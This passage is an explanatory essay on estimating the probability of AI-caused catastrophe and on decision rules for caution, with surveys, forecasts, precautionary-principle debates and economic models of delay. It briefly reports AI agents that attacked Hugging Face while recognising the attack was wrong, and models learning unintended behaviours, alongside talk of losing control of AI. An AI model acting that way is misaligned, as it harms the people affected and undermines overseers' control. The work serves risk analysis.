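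In a commentary on the survival stories, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that neither side can treat its own view as the default. He also notes that an incomplete list of ways to survive makes the risk look too high, while an incomplete list of routes to catastrophe makes it look too low. He therefore proposes using the first list to estimate an upper bound on the risk and the second to estimate a lower bound. If the lower bound came out higher than the upper, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

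Dung thinks the survival stories leave out a future in which many superintelligent systems, perhaps each with its own aims, prevent one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they are happy to add this as a fifth story. They accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk in principle, but doubt that it overstates the risk by much. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and say it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

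The comparison with friends missing a party is too generous, because people have seen that happen many times and know the reasons, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation deal with superintelligence. Dung's bounds are also limited. They correct only for what someone has left out, so a person who is badly wrong about alignment will get both bounds wrong.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question was conducted in 2023 by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. Each participant received one of three similar questions. The most general was how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of power for humanity. Another covered only catastrophes due to people's inability to control AI, and the third covered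 only the next 100 years.

Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 70% even without the most extreme tenth.

People often misquote such results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5%, and that question covered disempowerment as well as death.

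AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. A more recent survey, by the news site Cybernews, is smaller and weaker. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% of the 103 AI researchers who took part in October found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Their answers don't give a probability of catastrophe, and almost half of the 103 expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

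Survey estimates can depend more on who answers and how the question is worded than on what respondents know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a version of the general AI Impacts question before the event began. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

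Experts are also a selected group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to give their low estimates less weight. But those who know these ideas best have often gone into AI safety because they were already worried. Carlsmith says this of himself, his friends and his colleagues.

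Forecasting tournaments also collect estimates from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, superforecasters' estimates of existential risk were about a tenth of the specialists' estimates.

The gap does not appear for smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates, collected between May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The gap comes from a different panel in a different year, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that superforecasters think serious harm from AI is likely but doubt Carlsmith's fifth claim, which is roughly that the harm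 would become total.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points due to AI. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk for the century at one in six, with about ten percentage points due to AI.

Estimates from AI systems vary much less than estimates from people. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine-tenths of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are not independent, because the models were trained on much of the same writing, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

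### Individual estimates in 2026

The figures that made news in 2026 are hard to compare because they concern different events over different periods. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which prompted the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Tegmark's estimate is for losing control of AI, which would not necessarily kill anyone. He told CBS News that the chance of this happening in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if companies race to build superintelligent robots without restraint.

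*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher estimates of the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Spread evenly over the years each estimate covers, Carlsmith's original 5% is a risk of about 0.1% a year, Hubinger's 10% is about 1%, and Williams's 70% is about 33%. Part of that range comes from the condition Williams attached. Most estimates have no such condition, so they include a guess about how careful people will be. If someone puts the risk at 2% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly, it would be a mistake to cite her figure as a reason not to regulate it.

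### Are the numbers worth having?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a count of asteroids. There are no past cases of superintelligence and no tested theory of it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a good record of predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can judge an unprecedented event.

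The estimates support much of this criticism. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year, and estimates from groups of well-informed people differ by a factor of ten.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of doom are not. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but people can check many of the claims it rests on, such as whether training produces harmful aims or whether AI causes a disaster on the scale that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. Forecasters who keep getting these wrong should lose credibility on extinction.

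Carlsmith sympathizes with people who distrust all forecasts decades ahead, but replies that their actions will often express bets about the future anyway. Suppose a homeowner declines to pay £300 a year to insure a £300,000 house against fire. If money is her only concern, she is acting as if the chance of losing the house in any year is below one in a thousand, even if she refuses to name a figure. A government that lets companies build superintelligence without any safeguards is making the same kind of bet.

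This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that declining to estimate the risk is neutral, but it doesn't make the published figures reliable. The homeowner only has to believe that the chance is below a certain level, and she could be right about that without knowing the exact number. Similarly, a government could decide about AI using a wide range of probabilities, provided the whole range falls on one side of the level at which caution becomes worthwhile. If the range includes that level, a more precise-looking number will help only if it is based on new evidence.

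## How likely must a catastrophe be before caution is justified?

Step 5 has no single probability threshold, because the threshold depends on what losses a cautious measure causes and how much risk it removes. The usual way to combine these is expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. By this test, a cautious measure is justified when the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss from the catastrophe, is greater than the losses the measure causes.

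Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that delaying AI by a year would forgo benefits worth 8 million lives, perhaps because new medicines would arrive a year later. Eight million is 0.1% of 8 billion, so the delay's expected benefits would equal its losses if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The test depends on how much a delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, not on how high that probability is. A delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 9.9% saves as many lives on average as one that cuts it from 0.2% to 0.1%.

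The probability of catastrophe limits how much a precaution can help, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. If the risk is below 0.1%, the delay in this example can't be justified even if it makes AI perfectly safe. Most measures would remove only part of the risk, so the risk would have to be higher to justify the same delay.

| Cost of the measure, in lives | Share of the risk it removes | Probability of catastrophe at which it breaks even |
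|---|---|---|
| 8 million | All | 0.1% |
| 8 million | 10% | 1% |
| 8 million | 1% | 10% |
| 80,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

A government that puts the risk at 1% should therefore accept a year's delay that would remove a quarter of the risk, but not one that would remove only a hundredth of it.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Expected-value calculations become harder to trust when the loss includes future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10^16 people will live in the future. Bostrom argued in 2013 that, on such assumptions, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. The year's delay would then break even if it lowered the risk by less than one in a billion. Nobody could detect an effect that small, or tell whether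 a delay would lower the risk by that much or raise it.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave this kind of problem its name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill a vast number of people. A few symbols can specify the number, although the universe has too few atoms to write it out in full. On one standard method, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest complete description gets longer. But a slightly longer description can specify a vastly larger number, so the threatened loss can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, and worried that an AI that weighted losses by such probabilities would let the threat override everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

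*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

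The dialogue makes Pascal's assumptions clear, though Bostrom does not say where Pascal goes wrong. Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and he does not mind risk. Someone who gave up either assumption might keep the wallet. Pascal also makes the mistake of accepting a single probability for any promise, however generous. Earlier, when the mugger offered to repay him 2,000 times over, he answered that this was much less likely than a smaller repayment. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

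Yudkowsky later considered building this into the rules by making a claim less probable in proportion to the number of people one person could affect if it were true. He found that someone who followed such a rule would still refuse to believe the stranger even after the stranger had torn a hole in the sky. He was not satisfied with this but had no better proposal. In practice he refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge effects. He has written that he is usually willing to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1%, but that 10% is much too high to ignore. The lower figure may suit a person choosing a career, but it is too high for a government, since a 0.1% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 8 million.

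Other philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something good enough can be better than a certain benefit. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research that has a tiny probability of leading to infinitely many future lives. One argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades, starting with the claim that a 99% chance of saving ten people seems better than saving one for certain. If it is always right to accept a probability 1% smaller in return for saving ten times as many people, then after 2,300 trades the chance of saving anyone is about one in ten billion. To avoid this result, a person has to refuse one of the trades, even though it looks as good as the ones before it.

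Every solution to this puzzle has strange consequences. A case for caution that depended on resolving it would be weak, and so, for the same reason, would a case for human-level AI that depended on the self-indication assumption.

### Why 1% is different from a bare possibility

People who warn about AI mostly do not rely on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that they give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and compares these with the chance that a library that gives away free ice cream one day a week is doing so today. Even 1% is a hundred trillion times the probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger's claim. The author doubts that the chance of extinction within ten years is anywhere near 10%, but thinks that anyone who disputes such an estimate has to dispute the evidence for it.

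In 1939, Leo Szilard was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called the possibility remote and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if people might die of it, and that he would take a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia seriously. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the story. He sees no physical reason for a figure as low as 10%, and suspects that Fermi made it up because he felt that a senior scientist should sound sceptical. Both lessons apply to AI, where a confident estimate of almost zero needs as much support as a confident estimate of 50%.

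Even when a risk is large, each person may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of a close election with ten million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote may be about one in a million, yet few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. The same is true of someone who helps look for dangerous asteroids. One more AI safety researcher may lower the risk of catastrophe by very little, but thousands could lower it enough that a society can weigh paying for them as it would any other expense.

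Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to the way some people arrive at figures such as 1%. They assign a modest probability to an implausible claim, offer little new evidence for it, and rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. He points out that anyone can invent more claims of this kind. Pascal's wager had this problem, because for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who punishes them. A probability of 1% for a surprising claim therefore needs a substantial argument.

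This is a good objection to anyone who picks 1% because it sounds humble. It is weaker when the figure rests on evidence, such as the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face while recognising that the attack was wrong. The objection also applies to claims about the benefits of caution. Someone who says that a policy would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points may have made up that figure too, and researchers have collected much less evidence about what policies achieve than about what models do.

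The mere possibility that AI will destroy humanity does not justify caution, because delaying AI could also destroy humanity. For example, people might lack an AI system that would have stopped an engineered plague. Someone who knows only that both outcomes are possible cannot tell whether caution would raise or lower the risk. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about the long-term future to argue that buying him a pint has an infinitesimal chance of affecting the fate of humanity. If that were a good reason to buy the pint, an equally small chance that buying it would harm humanity would be a good reason not to.

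### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has shown the harm to be likely. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Strong forms require precaution against any serious hazard that is scientifically plausible.

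Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a government can't refuse to fund AI safety tests just because nobody has proved that superintelligence would be dangerous. Critics call this trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks that it still rules out any method of making decisions that lets scientific uncertainty lead to endless delay. This matters for AI because nobody can demonstrate in advance how far a given measure would reduce the risk, so a government that waited for such a demonstration would never act.

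Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, apply a strong form of the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that companies should have to prove their products safe, rather than the public having to prove them dangerous. They also claim that controlling a self-improving AI is impossible, and that showing it is probably safe isn't enough when the stakes are so high. If they are right, no company could ever meet their standard for a superintelligence, so their demand for evidence would amount to a permanent ban, although they ask for a pause.

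The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form rules out every option, because precautions have dangers of their own. Banning a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one. Halting AI research might delay a cure for cancer, or let a less careful country build the first superintelligence. These harms are serious and at least as plausible as some of those a halt is meant to prevent, so the strong principle would forbid both halting the research and continuing it.

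Steel considers several replies and finds most of them inadequate. One is to apply the principle only when the evidence for a harm reaches some minimum, but the evidence for the precaution's own harms may reach it too. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, even if widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible harm just because people were thinking of a different one. A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. This does not help governments, because regulating is also an act, and they are responsible for any harm it causes.

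### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids Sunstein's objection by narrowing the principle. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. Steel summarizes the conditions under which Gardiner would use it:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
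- The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every other option might lead to catastrophe.

AI does not fit these conditions well. People know something about the probabilities, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. No proposed measure is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Safety research is cheap but could fail, while a worldwide halt might be more effective but would cost a great deal. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't clearly support any actual AI policy, though it comes closest to supporting measures that cost almost nothing.

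Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a measure that sacrifices little is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any rule would recommend it, so we learn little from the case about which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also expresses doubt that Gardiner has captured what people mean by precaution. It instead proposes a handful of practices from navigation, and argues that nobody can rank them from weaker to stronger.

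*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. People may be unable to give precise probabilities and decide to act as if the unfavourable ones are correct, or they may know the probabilities and still give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a government thinks that a year's delay would lower the risk by between zero and 0.5 percentage points. Pessimism about AI alone would favour the delay, but a consistent pessimist would also assume that the delay might fail to lower the risk and still result in 8 million deaths. The second reason is more useful to defenders of caution. Someone who thinks that human extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths can accept the delay for a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points, provided the delay does reduce the risk.

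All these rules need some limit on which outcomes to consider, or anyone could change the worst case by imagining a worse one. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle, despite their disagreements, seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. So even the literature most sympathetic to caution does not support being careful merely because a catastrophe is possible in principle.

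### Precautions in proportion

Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, the principle that the severity of a precaution should match how plausible and serious the threat is. He divides this into two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that meet the first requirement, those with smaller downsides are preferable.

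A precautionary rule for AI has to specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. For example, the rule might be that if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could cause an existential catastrophe, developers must let outside experts test their systems before release. There is some evidence that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe and very little that outside testing could, so requiring the tests is consistent with the rule. It is also much less burdensome than a ban.

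A halt in one country is harder to justify, because the same rule counts against it if there is also some evidence that less careful developers elsewhere would take the lead and cause the catastrophe themselves. Steel argues similarly that the principle cannot justify a preemptive invasion, such as that of Iraq in 2003, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

The result depends heavily on how one describes the harm. In the worked example, a year's delay leads to 8 million deaths, which most people would call a catastrophe. A rule against activities that could be catastrophic would therefore count against both the delay and AI, while a rule against activities that could be existentially catastrophic would count only against AI. Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, complains that Steel leaves terms like "catastrophic" and "irreversible"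 vague, and that in practice he seems to call damage irreversible if recovery takes a long time. This vagueness matters less for human extinction, which is irreversible by any definition, but it could be a serious problem for lesser harms from AI.

Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm more than once. Scientists may lean towards finding a danger, a government may choose a precautionary rule because of that danger, and regulators may then apply the rule cautiously. The same would happen with AI if testers reported only the worst behaviour they could provoke and officials then added a safety margin. An honest estimate with one deliberate allowance for uncertainty would be easier to defend.

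### The value of waiting

Caution can also be worthwhile because people are still learning. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and knowledge is growing, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own, known as option value. For example, people who leave a valley wild can still dam it later, when they know more about whether the dam is worth permanently losing the valley.

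Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and otherwise brings a benefit of 200. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 units, which is a reason to go ahead. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 190, but if research during that year revealed a danger, people could cancel the project.

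| Chance that the research reveals a danger, if there is one | Average value of waiting | Average value of building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 80 |
| 9% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 121 | 80 |
| 100% | 171 | 80 |

Waiting is better if the research has more than a 9% chance of finding a real danger. This follows from the expected-value test when it includes the option to decide later, which people often overlook by comparing only "build" with "never build."

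Waiting has no such value if nobody learns anything or if people would go ahead whatever they learned. Some of the learning may also require progress in AI. Researchers learned much of what they know about misconduct by AI models from experiments on capable models, which they could not have run on the models of 2015. Delay can also close options. A careful developer that stops for a year may lose its lead, and patients can die while a medicine is delayed. Still, if AI research continues, people can usually decide to slow down later, though a permanent loss of control would remove that option and every other.

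### Which rules accept possibility alone

| Rule | Can possibility alone justify caution? | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a limit on the possible loss | No | An estimate of how much the measure lowers the risk |
| Expected value, with no limit on the possible loss | Yes, but it can justify the opposite too | Any difference in probability, however small |
| Weak precautionary principle | No | A real threat of serious harm and a cost-effective measure |
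| Strong precautionary principle | Yes, if any conceivable harm counts as plausible | A way to set aside the harms of caution |
| Gardiner's worst-case rule | No | Realistic outcomes and a cheap, fully effective measure |
| Steel's proportionality | Only in versions that set no standard of evidence | A precaution that the same rule does not count against |
| Option value | No | A chance to learn of the danger in time and act on it |

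Rules that justify caution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible also give equally good reasons against caution. The other rules require some evidence, though not always a precise probability. Gardiner's rule, for example, requires no probabilities, but it applies only to measures so cheap and effective that few people would oppose them.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists have faced possible but unproved catastrophes before. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found weak assumptions in Teller's calculation. Further work indicated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could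 replace it. The physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project, said in 1959 that he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe rejected the idea that anyone had calculated such a probability. If Compton did have this limit, it was much stricter than the expected-value test requires. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. Compton would have had to count future generations, or treat extinction as worse than the deaths it involves, to justify such a strict limit.

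In a report dated 1946, after three atomic bombs had exploded, Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. In 1954 American physicists made a serious error about another fusion reaction. They expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout injured people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists of 1945 were right about the atmosphere, but the accident shows the risk they took in relying on a calculation.

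### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. They had no evidence that this would happen, but they could describe how it might.

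Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to stop certain kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments but resume most of the work under safety measures matched to each experiment's estimated risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued rules based on these recommendations in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were low. By 1982 patients were using insulin made by altered bacteria.

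The pause lasted about seven months and affected a small field, so it could be worthwhile even if disaster was unlikely. It also fits the argument from option value, because the scientists used the time to work out safeguards and later changed the rules as they learned more. The outcome does not show whether the caution was necessary, since the experiments might have been harmless anyway.

### Particle colliders and faulty arguments

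Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Four physicists, including Frank Wilczek, reviewed the possibilities. They argued mainly that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying it.

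The same fears returned before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Critics pointed out that the comparison with cosmic rays was imperfect, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists answered that very dense stars would stop even the fast ones, and that such stars have survived. Both laboratories went ahead and no disaster followed, but this is weak evidence about the size of the original risk, since nobody would have survived to observe a disaster.

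Some early reassurances were weaker than they sounded. One group of physicists put the chance that ten years of work at Brookhaven would cause a disaster at no more than one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent observed that, with a world population of 6 billion, this limit allowed for an average of 120 deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment with that many expected deaths.

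In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg identified a more general problem. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The true risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a fatal error, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

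The same correction applies to AI. A company that calculates a very small chance of losing control of its system should not report that figure as the risk unless it is equally sure that its methods work. The size of the correction depends on how likely disaster is if the safety argument is wrong, so it does not always imply a high risk. For colliders, there was little independent reason to think disaster was likely in that case. There is more reason for AI, because models have already learned to do things their developers did not intend.

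### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the mirror images of some of these molecules, and some biologists had hoped eventually to make a whole bacterium from them. Some of the 38 scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves.

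Immune systems and many of the viruses that kill bacteria recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules. The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants, and supported this with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, but wanted work on mirror molecules for medicines to continue. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits.

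This is a strong form of precaution, since it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build the organism. Unlike Hunt and Yampolskiy's proposal, it would restrict very little that people now depend on. The scientists did not need a precise estimate of the probability of disaster, because they could explain in detail how it could happen and stopping early would sacrifice few benefits. Defenders of caution about AI can also describe how a catastrophe might happen, and experiments on real systems support parts of their account. But more than a billion people already use AI, and companies have spent enormous sums developing it, so a comparable restriction would have to prevent much more harm to be justified.

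## What would caution cost, and could it make things worse?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with good aims could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If he is right, a one-year delay could lead to tens of millions of additional deaths. The time needed for clinical trials would not reduce this number much, because even if a new treatment takes ten years to reach most patients, designing it a year later means they receive it a year later.

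Delay would also make people poorer. The economist Charles Jones considers a scenario in which AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%. In that case, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would otherwise have been. Scientific discoveries would come later too, including some that might protect people from engineered plagues or other dangers.

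### Bostrom's two answers about delay

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. He estimates that the 10^13 stars in our supercluster of galaxies could each support 10^10 people, so every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years would waste only 1% of a billion years.

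His 2026 paper counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose people must either launch it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, or never launch it. Launching increases their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

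| | *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | *Optimal Timing* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Everyone who might ever live | People alive now |
| What a delay loses | A tiny part of a very long future | The people who die while waiting |
| What extinction loses | The whole of that future | The rest of the lives of people alive now |
| Advice | Put safety far ahead of speed | Accept some risk to avoid a long delay |

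The papers do not contradict each other. The earlier one says that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, and the later one leaves future generations for another study.

The 97% figure also assumes that the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. The table gives the best delay according to his formula.

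| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and it soon becomes unnecessary if the work progresses very fast. In the case with the 9.4-year delay, people launch the system while it still has a 19% chance of killing everyone, because another year of safety work would save fewer existing people, on average, than would die during that year.

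The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are still far from old age. Over the next few years, waiting would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the formula implies, which makes longer delays worthwhile.

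Bostrom also allows for people's dislike of risk, which lengthens the best delay. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining lifespan doubles or they die at once. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent, although at 58 he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

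People who care only about their own survival may accept gambles that are bad for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors should accept a higher risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few company heads, even if they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

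### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by about 10% but brings a 1% risk of extinction. People should continue until the value they put on another year of life is ten times their annual consumption, because at that point a 1% chance of losing everything cancels a 10% gain. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about six, below the threshold of ten.

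How long it takes to reach ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start using the AI, whether gamma is 1 or 2.

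Jones's other model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve from 1% to 0.5%, which would extend life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for these gains. Jones reports the figures for higher incomes and for both gains together. The figures for longer lives alone follow from his equations.

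| Gamma | Higher incomes only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because, when gamma is above 1, there is a limit to how much welfare wealth can add. With gamma at 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of welfare, and no amount of money can raise this above 7. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%, partly because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the limit anyway. But an extra year of life adds at least 6 units, however rich people are. The promise of cures is therefore a much better argument for taking risks than the promise of growth.

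Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk. He also notes that delay might make AI safer, which the model leaves out.

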